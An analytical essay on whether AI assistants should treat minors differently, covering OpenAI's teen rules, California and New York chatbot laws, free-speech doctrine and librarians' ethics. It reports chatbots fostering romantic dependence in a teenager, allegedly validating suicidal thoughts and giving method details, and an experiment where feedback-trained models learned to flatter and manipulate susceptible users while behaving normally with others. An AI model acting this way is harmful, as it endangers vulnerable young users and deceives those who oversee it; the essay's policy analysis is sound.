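# Should AI Assistants Behave Differently for Minors? Company Policies Judged by the Law and Ethics of Children's Access to Information

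## What AI assistants do differently for users under 18

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Teenagers use them for homework, health questions and sometimes company. Several of the companies that make them now apply stricter rules to the account of anyone they believe to be a minor (under 18). These rules make up the assistant's teen mode. California and New York have passed laws that will make parts of a teen mode compulsory.

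American librarians, school boards, parents and judges were arguing about what adults may keep from the young, and which adults may do it, long before AI assistants existed. People now take four positions from that argument in the debate over AI. The first is that assistants should be stricter with minors by default. The second, which comes from librarians' professional ethics, is that minors should have the same access as adults. The third is that parents should decide, and the fourth is that children should be protected from harm without having information withheld from them.

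Choosing between these positions requires knowing what a teen mode restricts. Some of its rules limit companion features, which means behaviour that simulates a personal relationship, such as romantic talk or claims to have feelings. An assistant can follow these rules, for example by declining to play a fourteen-year-old's boyfriend, without keeping any facts from her. Other rules limit information, such as an explanation of how contraception works. Companies and legislatures tend to group both kinds of rule under safety, so separating them takes some care.

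### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nothing overrides them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can write, then instructions from outside developers, then the user's requests, and last, guidelines that context alone can displace. OpenAI gives the user's age as an example of a reason to vary the system rules. Because those rules outrank the user's requests, a fifteen-year-old cannot, on paper, talk the assistant out of them.

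In the same edition, OpenAI wrote that it puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". It also committed to giving ChatGPT's users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information".

In December 2025 the company added Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17. It previewed them with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives four commitments:

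- the safety of teenagers comes first, "even when it may conflict with other goals";
- the model should point teenagers towards people and sources of help outside the chat;
- it should neither talk down to teenagers nor deal with them as if they were adults;
- it should be open with them about what they can expect from it.

The first of these matters most for access to information, because it puts a teenager's safety ahead of other interests when they conflict. Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage* singled out "maximum intellectual freedom" as one of those interests. The Model Spec's general principles, including the one about safety-critical information, still apply to teenagers, so they can conflict with the priority on safety within a single conversation.

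OpenAI also named six areas in which the model should take extra care with minors: suicide and self-harm, romantic or sexual roleplay, explicit or graphic material, dangerous substances and activities, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI turned these principles into a separate product. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) repeats the four commitments and tightens the rules on companion features. The earlier rules blocked romantic and sexualised roleplay. Under the updated rules, ChatGPT should also avoid using any romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness.

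Those are the clearest prohibitions OpenAI has announced for minors, and none of them withholds a fact. The announcements call for softer measures when a conversation moves into a higher-risk area. The model should give teenagers "stronger guardrails, safer alternatives" and encouragement to find help offline, and should urge them to contact emergency services if danger is imminent. Neither announcement names a factual question that a teenager may not ask. OpenAI's stated aim is to reduce exposure to material that may be "harmful or developmentally inappropriate" while leaving room to learn and explore. The model therefore has to decide whether to answer a question about how much alcohol is dangerous with the plain figures, a more cautious version or a helpline number. It could end up withholding very little or a great deal, depending on how OpenAI trains it to apply the policy.

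One restriction concerns schoolwork rather than danger. If a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, ChatGPT for Teens can steer them to Study Mode, which works through a problem with guiding questions. A sixteen-year-old who wants the solution to an algebra exercise may get these questions first, while an adult can get the solution right away.

The remaining differences are in the product around the model. Teenagers see reminders to take breaks, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and warnings before they upload sensitive images. Parents who link their accounts can change some settings and receive alerts in limited high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, safe search is on by default for teenagers in Atlas, the company's web browser, and hides explicit links from their results. That setting does restrict information, though search engines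 had such filters long before AI assistants existed.

OpenAI puts an account into ChatGPT for Teens if the user gives an age between 13 and 17, or if the company's system estimates that the user is under 18. This estimate, called age prediction, is based on how the person uses the account. When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age or lacks information, it applies the under-18 rules, so some adults will get the teenagers' assistant until they verify their age. How many depends on how accurate the estimates are.

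OpenAI presented the principles as intended behaviour, and it acknowledged in the October 2025 rulebook that the models then in use did not yet fully match the Model Spec.

### Other companies

Other companies have set different rules for minors. As of 2025, Anthropic's terms required Claude users to be at least 18, so its plan to predict which users are underage, which Briefly reported alongside OpenAI's, is meant to find and exclude minors. Google opened Gemini to teenagers in 2023, with added safeguards, and in 2025 began letting younger children use it through parent-managed accounts. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would limit its AI's replies to teenagers to what a PG-13 film might contain. That same month, Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 but keep other creative features open to them.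 Companies often revise such terms, and the positions described here date from 2025 or earlier.

The approaches differ a good deal in how much information they keep from teenagers. Character.AI removed the feature that most resembles a relationship. An 18-and-over rule like Claude's removes everything, though it sounds like the more ordinary policy. A sixteen-year-old who is turned away loses Claude's explanations of chemistry as well as anything that might have hurt her.

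### California

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, workplace tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices, but not general assistants that people also confide in.

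*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, summarises what SB 243 requires. For every user, the chatbot's operator must maintain a protocol to prevent suicidal or self-harm content, refer people in crisis to a hotline, and make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For a user it knows to be a minor, the operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and repeat the reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Of the duties specific to minors, only the last limits content, and it does not restrict written information about sex.

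Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that year, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said he wanted a new bill in 2026, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it.

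The signed text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing any of fourteen things with a child under 18. Most of the fourteen concern companion features and manipulation. The chatbot must not:

- claim to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion;
- express or simulate romantic interest in the child;
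- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- use praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- discourage breaks, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going;
- encourage the child to hide use of the chatbot or get round parental controls.

Only a few items come close to restricting information, and they are fairly narrow. The chatbot must not encourage self-harm, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or harm to others, but explaining what alcohol does to the liver is not encouragement to drink. It also must not engage in "obscene matter" with a child. The law takes its definition of that term from section 311 of California's Penal Code, which is the state's standard for adults and covers less sexual material than a state may keep from minors.

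The item most likely to keep a teenager from getting an answer bans chatbots from attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioural health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The law allows a chatbot to tell a girl the usual signs of appendicitis, but if she lists her symptoms and asks what is wrong with her, she is asking for a diagnosis. An operator worried about lawsuits may not trust its model to tell the two requests apart.

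California's legislators saw some of this risk. Under a separate clause, the fourteen prohibitions do not stop a chatbot from giving a child "age-appropriate information or resources concerning abuse, neglect, bullying, or other unsafe circumstances". A teenager whose stepfather hits her can therefore still ask a chatbot what to do. The clause does not mention sexual health, sexuality, drugs or politics. None of the prohibitions bans those subjects outright, so they may not need the protection, but operators have no express assurance about them.

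The law's default settings may restrict access to information more than any of its content rules. Unless a parent changes them, a child may use a chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications are off by default, and so is memory of earlier conversations, though there is some latitude on memory for users aged 16 and over. If no parent has linked an account, nobody can change these defaults. The time limits apply to chat on any topic, so a seventeen-year-old whose parents don't know about the setting has the same two hours a day to get help with calculus and to talk about feeling lonely.

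Under the signed text, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent, if doing so would not endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves as a result of the conversations. Lecher described a stricter rule, writing that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

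SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors and sets no delayed date for the deletion. On California's usual timetable, the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the bill's new duties don't begin until 1 July. On a plain reading, operators in California will have to follow the general suicide protocol and the general disclosure rule during those six months, but very little that is specific to minors.

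### New York

A New York law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of all ages. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, its main duties are to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer the user to help, and interrupt long sessions with a notice. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S.9051-B, which is about minors.

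The signed version of the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Every general assistant fits that description. The act exempts customer service tools, internal business tools, and research or technical assistants that cannot respond on any other topic. The last exemption does not cover ChatGPT, which responds on nearly every topic.

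New York's law bars operators from giving minors twelve "unsafe" features. Many match California's restrictions: outputs that suggest the assistant is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, or encourage secrecy and isolation. New York goes further than California in several places, where rules aimed at companionship also affect what a teenager can learn.

One clause bars outputs suggesting that the assistant is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human. Read literally, it could stop a history student from interviewing a simulated Frederick Douglass. Another bars anything framed as the assistant's personal opinion, even when the user has asked for one. The assistant can still report what critics think of a novel, but it would have to rephrase its view of a student's essay so that it isn't framed as an opinion. A third bars the use of health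 or personal details that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A boy who mentioned a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Tuesday would have to mention it again. California's limit on memory has an exception for information necessary to a child's safety, but New York's does not.

Two further clauses in New York's law restrict content directly. One bars outputs that endorse, promote or "facilitate" suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or unlawful drug or alcohol use. "Facilitate" is hard to interpret, since advice on taking a drug more safely arguably makes taking it easier. The other bars outputs that "describe" sexually explicit conduct, and it relies on a federal definition, written for images, that depends on whether the depiction is graphic or lascivious. A matter-of-fact account of how conception happens probably falls outside that definition,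 but an operator has only the definition to rely on, because New York has no counterpart to California's clause protecting information on abuse and bullying.

The legislature loosened some parts of the bill and tightened another before passing it. It removed two provisions from the version that the New York State Senate took up in January 2026, one that would have let injured individuals sue and one that would have stopped assistants from referring to themselves as "I" or "me". The original version restricted flattery only where an assistant put it ahead of the user's safety, but the signed version restricts it without that condition.

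Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI governance, sees the law's wording as an enforcement problem. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In the same report, Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. Both may be right. An operator that faces a penalty for each violation, under categories nobody has yet interpreted, has reason to restrict more than the law requires.

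Age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, works differently under each of the three laws.

| | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S.9051-B (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the operator does not know the user's age | No minor-specific duties apply | Operator uses an age signal from the device or app store, or gives everyone the child protections | The twelve features stay off until an age check shows the user is an adult |
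| Who can sue | Anyone the violation injures | Public prosecutors; a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent | The state attorney general |
| Sums at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, plus actual damages in private suits | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and possible destruction of data |
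| Minor-specific duties begin | January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2027 |

Under New York's rule in the first row, adults who decline an age check also get the restricted assistant, and stating that they are over 18 does not count as a check. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. As LaCasse noted in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, operators have little time to prepare because the law takes effect about nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

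Congress has not set a national rule. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, but a year later Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states against regulating it themselves. States can also use older laws. In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a suit can change how an assistant treats teenagers without new legislation.

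### Why the First Amendment reaches the statutes and not the companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Its text mentions only Congress, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states and their agencies, including public schools and public libraries. It does not restrict private companies, a limit lawyers call the state action rule.

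The Court applied the rule strictly in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019). A private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public-access cable channels suspended two producers, who sued. The Court held that the non-profit was not a government actor and so could not have violated the First Amendment, even though New York City had chosen it to run the channels. The majority described three main exceptions. A private body is bound by the Constitution if it performs a function that has traditionally and exclusively belonged to government, if government compels it to take the particular action, or if government acts jointly with it. Running an AI assistant has never been a government function, so the first exception does not help a teenager who objects to ChatGPT's rules.

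Freedom of speech also gives listeners a right to receive information, a claim against the government cutting them off from what others are willing to say. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), addressees successfully challenged a federal law under which the Post Office held foreign mail that officials classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. In Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council (1976), customers challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects the recipient as well as the source where a willing speaker exists.

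The right to receive information depends on a willing speaker and applies only against the government. If OpenAI decides that ChatGPT will not discuss some subject with a sixteen-year-old, she has no constitutional claim, because the government has not interfered and the company is not willing to speak. Courts have not settled whether an assistant's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death declined to hold at that early stage that it does, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

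A statute is different because the government itself decides to restrict access. Users and companies can challenge SB 1119 or S.9051-B directly, and whether those laws would survive depends on constitutional doctrine on minors. Government pressure can also be challenged when there is no statute. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A company that changes its rules because it expects regulation has still made a private choice, but it may not have made one if it gave in to an official's threat.

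A public school that gives its pupils an AI assistant and decides which subjects to block makes a government decision about access to information, much as it does when it buys or removes library books. This mostly doesn't apply to ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI designed it for learning outside the classroom.

The case law on libraries and schools governs an AI assistant directly only when a state mandates the assistant's behaviour or a public institution deploys it. When ChatGPT declines to speak romantically to a fifteen-year-old in Ohio, it is following OpenAI's own rules, and the First Amendment does not apply. From July 2027, California will also require this refusal by law, and a court can review whether the state was entitled to do so. In the Ohio example, library law can serve only as a standard of comparison, and a company is free to adopt or ignore its reasoning about what to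 withhold from the young.

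## The case for stricter treatment of minors by default

On the protective view, an assistant should be more cautious with a young user from the first message, without waiting for a parent to ask or for something to go wrong. Its best-known American supporters are the American Psychological Association (APA), which is the country's largest organisation of psychologists, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and parents whose children died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Some of these supporters appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists witnesses including Matthew Raine, whose son Adam was one of the children who died, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media.

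These groups went on to shape state law. New York's bill came out of a partnership with Common Sense Media and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). When the bill passed, Common Sense Media (2026) thanked Adam's mother, Maria Raine, for speaking out. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) includes a photograph of her in California beside Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, taken the day Governor Newsom signed SB 1119.

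### From adolescent development to a company's duty

Teenagers have less control over their impulses than adults and are easier to influence. Mitch Prinstein, who testified for the APA at the Senate hearing, spoke of young people's "heightened vulnerabilities", though his testimony was mainly about chatbots sold directly to consumers (Prinstein, 2025). In a health advisory that June, the APA had already warned that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from real understanding. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the advisory's conclusion that this probably makes them more likely to trust AI characters and be swayed by them, especially when a character poses as a friend or mentor.

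The case for stricter defaults also rests on how assistants differ from books. A novel about despair has the same words for every reader, whereas an assistant replies to what a teenager has just told it, adjusts to her mood and continues for as long as she keeps typing. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a distressed teenager may well have.

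A recent lawsuit depends on this difference. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it brought up dark existential ideas he had not asked about. The complaint concerns how ChatGPT allegedly handled the subject over several sessions, not his access to Stoic writing, which any good library would have lent him.

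Supporters of the protective view also argue that companies profit from use, and so have a reason to build assistants that people find hard to leave. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that Newsom vetoed, traces the problem to developers rewarding models for responses that users like in the short term, which teaches the models to flatter. The analysis cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues, who trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Without anyone having to intend harm, this training taught the models to tell some users what they wanted to hear, and one model encouraged a recovering addict to use methamphetamine again. When only a small share of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to single them out and behaved normally with the rest.

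That experiment involved no real people, let alone teenagers. But in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model four days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering.

If all this is right, the company is best placed to prevent harm, because a teenager may not recognise manipulation and her parents usually cannot see the conversation. One mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said that Apple's store had offered Character.AI as "fun and safe" for ages 12 and up, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025). She had little reason to watch for a risk when the app was described as safe. Legislation that Newsom signed in September 2026 follows the same reasoning. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did to remove them and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports.

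If a company owes special care only to users it knows to be minors, it benefits from not finding out who is a minor. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* reported that child-safety advocates criticised California's SB 243 because companies can so easily claim not to know. Protecting all users by default, until the company has reason to believe a user is an adult, removes that advantage, though it places some burden on adults.

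### How far the developmental research goes

Psychologists have good evidence that peers influence young people's risk-taking more than older adults'. In a 2005 experiment, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game in which going further earned more points but risked a crash. Some played alone and others with two people their own age. The presence of peers raised risk-taking much more among 13-to-16-year-olds and 18-to-22-year-olds than among older adults. Companion chatbots are built to resemble peers, though they aren't peers, so it is reasonable to worry that they might influence minors in a similar way.

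Steinberg and four colleagues later tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 for *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009). On reasoning and memory, 16-year-olds did about as well as adults. On impulse control, resistance to peer influence and thinking about the future, people were still maturing in their twenties. The paper replied to critics who said the APA had contradicted itself before the Supreme Court by arguing in one case that adolescents were mature enough to decide on an abortion and in another that they were too immature to face the death penalty. It argued that the two situations call on different abilities. A teenager can weigh a medical decision over several days with advice, and still act rashly when upset and under pressure from friends.

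A sixteen-year-old girl who asks how two kinds of contraception compare is using reasoning abilities close to an adult's. When she is upset at one in the morning and talking to a character that says it loves her, she is in the kind of situation where adolescents show worse judgment. The research therefore supports limiting companion features in teen modes much more strongly than limiting information, at least for older teenagers. It gives some support to both limits for thirteen-year-olds, who are still behind adults in reasoning as well.

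Developmental psychology gives no particular support to a line at 18. *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, the APA's June 2025 advisory, treats adolescence as lasting from about age 10 to 25. A law that followed the psychology closely would protect many college graduates and treat twelve-year-olds differently from seventeen-year-olds. Legislators have other reasons to choose 18, chiefly that so many other laws already use it.

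These experiments also did not involve chatbots. The APA is more careful here than some of its allies. According to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025), the APA's advisory describes the effects of AI on adolescents as "nuanced and complex". In his written answers to senators after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein* (2025), Prinstein said the most powerful research would link records of how people use these platforms, with their consent, to their later health, schoolwork and social lives. Researchers still needed to carry out those studies.

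### The Garcia and Raine cases

Without such studies, two deaths have done more than anything else to move legislators.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in Florida in February 2024. He had formed what his mother, Megan Garcia, describes as a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued that October, alleging that the company had deliberately designed its chatbots to simulate human relationships. In messages reproduced in the California Legislature's analysis, Sewell wrote openly about suicide, and the chatbot stayed in character and told him not to talk like that. On his last night he wrote only of coming home to the chatbot, which asked him to do so. A rule against romantic roleplay with a 14-year-old would have ended the relationship long before that last exchange, which a filter for mentions of suicide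 could easily have missed.

In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The companies did not disclose the terms.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that over several months he came to depend on ChatGPT emotionally, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him extensive information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

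As far as public reports show, no jury has heard the Raines' claims either. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco court was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Focal News, a central dispute in these suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it took care.

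Chat logs quoted in a lawsuit are strong evidence of what a system wrote, and a single authentic transcript is enough to prove that a product can behave in a certain way with a child. But the plaintiffs choose which passages to quote, and early in a case the judge assumes that their allegations are true in order to decide whether the law offers a remedy. The logs also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, how often such conversations occur, or how many teenagers in the same state of mind got a helpline number and used it.

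The number of suits can mislead too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but they used the same counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight filings are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight investigations.

Even if every allegation is true, the two cases support different rules. Garcia's case is entirely about a companion feature. The Raines' case concerns both emotional dependence and information, because they say ChatGPT told their son things he should never have learned from it. But instructions for suicide are a very narrow category, and OpenAI's rules aim to keep them from adults too. The case is a good reason to enforce that rule properly, but a weak reason to give a sixteen-year-old less information than an adult about alcohol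 or sex.

### What Gallup found about loneliness

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of young people about AI with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 82% of respondents had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

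That last finding fits the protective view and other explanations equally well. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make teenagers lonelier, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. Gallup's researchers said their findings could not show which explanation was right. To find out, they would have had to follow the same people over time or compare similar groups with and without access.

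The sample also has limits. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), Gallup surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August. In 14 of those countries it used non-random online samples, so the percentages may not hold for young people in general. The sample includes many adults but no one as young as Sewell Setzer. The Pinterest Impact Fund, which is linked to a social media company, supported the work.

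Comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver mattered more to these young people's lives than their online habits. Those who had all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who lacked all three, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A teen mode can do little about these conditions, but they can matter to its design, because a teenager who feels unsafe at home may have few other places to ask for help.

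Smaller studies complicate the link with loneliness. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study in which the teenagers who did not use AI at all were the most isolated, while the largest group used it often but within limits and had the strongest social lives. The non-users were also the poorest group, so this correlation, like Gallup's, does not prove cause. A much smaller group gave AI human roles and showed the most high-risk use. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on a study of dependent AI use, told KEYT that loneliness barely predicted such use, but feeling like a burden to others did. If he is right, a company should worry more about what a teenager tells an assistant than about how many hours she spends with it.

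### The objection that broad rules amount to a ban

Critics of the protective view rarely dispute that some chatbots have treated children badly, but they argue that a rule broad enough to prevent this will push companies to exclude minors altogether.

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1064, which had passed its final votes by 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly. The bill would have kept a companion chatbot from anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of a list of harmful behaviours. These included encouraging disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent, but he wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban", and that teenagers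 need to learn how to use AI safely and question what it produces.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had already given the example of a general assistant asked for weight-loss tips, which is a foreseeable request. The answer might help most teenagers but encourage one with an eating disorder, which the assistant won't know about unless she mentions it. The coalition's members had money at stake, but their point is sound. A developer can make harmful answers rare but cannot honestly promise that a general language model is incapable of giving one, so AB 1064, read strictly, set a condition that no general assistant could meet.

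Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful characteristics, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and "would have still allowed for educational tools for children". Common Sense Media blamed lobbying by technology companies, and its chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, said the bill had placed very strict limits. Neither response, both reported by Axios, addresses the word "capable". The legislature addressed it a year later in SB 1119, which called for "reasonable measures" instead. An operator can meet that standard despite an occasional failure, so it has less reason to turn teenagers away.

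An employers' lobby raised the same objection in New York. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo of 9 May on an earlier version of the bill, warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. Some of the Council's complaints concerned lawsuits more than children, but others were about learning. The definition of a chatbot covered tutoring and homework tools, the Council wrote, with no exemption for education. A chatbot tutor that told a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer" might be giving a forbidden personal opinion. If companies withdrew such tools, the Council argued, students whose families cannot pay for a private tutor would lose the most.

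The legislature later removed two provisions, on first-person pronouns and private lawsuits, both of which the memo had attacked. It kept the broad definition, the clause on opinions and the twelve-hour limit on memory. The sponsors' choice of words did not help their case either. The Senate's own announcement in February had called the measure an "AI Chatbot Ban for Minors".

Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, answered the business groups by saying that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's and could no longer tell parents that they weren't taking children's safety seriously (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to pass a law, but it doesn't answer the Council's point about tutors, because a narrower bill could have covered ChatGPT's conversations with Adam without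 covering a reading tool.

Whether the laws will work as bans probably depends on a company's size. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens months before either state's new duties were due to take effect, so a large developer evidently sees a way to keep its teenage users. A small firm that offers a good algebra tutor but has no lawyers may find it cheaper to require users to be at least 18 than to comply.

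## The case for equal access: the professional ethics of librarians

A teenager who is too young to use an AI tutor can still go to a public library, where staff are expected under professional policy to serve her as they would an adult. The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for US librarians, holds that age alone is no reason to withhold information. The ALA cannot punish a library for ignoring its policies, but many libraries copy them into their own rules.

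### How age entered the Library Bill of Rights

Librarians came to this view late. In *Intellectual Freedom and the American Library Association*, Judith Krug (2003), who ran ALA's intellectual freedom office for about forty years, called it a myth that libraries have a tradition of intellectual freedom. She quoted a 1908 speech in which ALA president Arthur Bostwick said that the librarian had become "a censor of literature" and thanked Heaven that books about the pleasures of sin did not tempt librarians.

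ALA adopted the first version of its Library Bill of Rights in 1939, after libraries in several states banned *The Grapes of Wrath*. That version dealt with book selection and meeting rooms. In 1961, after a study of racial segregation, ALA added that libraries should not turn people away because of race, religion, national origin or political views. It added age and social views in 1967, the same year it held an institute on "Intellectual Freedom and the Teen-ager". According to Krug, ALA included age to settle a long dispute over whether minors should have access on the same basis as adults.

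Under today's Article V, a person's right to use a library "should not be denied or abridged because ...". By adding age to a list that originally began with race, ALA classed age limits as a form of discrimination, and it reaffirmed the inclusion of age in 1996. The comparison is open to dispute because a reader's age, unlike her race, sometimes affects what she can cope with.

A second text, the Freedom to Read Statement, dates from the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s. ALA's *Freedom to Read Statement Task Force Report* (2024) recounts that librarians and publishers drafted it together in 1953. The Statement opposes attempts to "confine adults to the reading matter deemed suitable for adolescents", which is roughly what happens to an adult who declines an age check under New York's chatbot law. The Statement is milder about young readers. It gives parents and teachers a duty to prepare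 children for what they will meet in life, which they cannot fulfill just by keeping children from works they are not ready for. This concedes that some works can come too early for some readers, a possibility Article V does not mention.

### What the policies require

ALA's *Access to Library Resources and Services for Minors*, one of its interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights, tells libraries not to restrict anyone's access because of age, apparent maturity, education or literacy. ALA adopted it in 1972 and last amended it in May 2025. Under this policy, a library should not set a minimum age for a card, limit which books a minor may borrow, or require a parent's permission to give a card to a child old enough to come in alone. Staff should not comment on whether a book suits a reader's assumed age. The exceptions concern safety and money. For example, a library may keep children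 away from expensive equipment.

ALA does accept some legal limits. In the same document, it quotes a Supreme Court passage that leaves states free to restrict speech that is obscene as to minors, meaning sexual material that states may keep from minors but not from adults. In the filtering entry of its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, ALA also acknowledges that minors have First Amendment rights "to a lesser degree" than adults.

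The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), the profession's global body, makes a little more allowance for childhood. In its code of ethics, with which it does not expect full compliance, IFLA asks librarians to serve everyone equitably "whatever their age", and to pay particular attention to young people's welfare when encouraging the ethical use of information. In its Internet Manifesto, IFLA (2024) calls young people a vulnerable group and asks for special protection of their right to information, intellectual freedom and privacy. Legislators in California and New York, by contrast, speak of protection mainly as shielding children from what a chatbot might say.

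### Why librarians object to age limits

The Canadian federation of library associations points out in a statement on children and youth that library users of every age vary in values, maturity and ability (CFLA-FCAB, 2024). A fifteen-year-old who looks after a mother with cancer may need to understand morphine doses, though most of her classmates never will. Steinberg's research on adolescents found differences between age-group averages, from which we can infer little about one particular girl.

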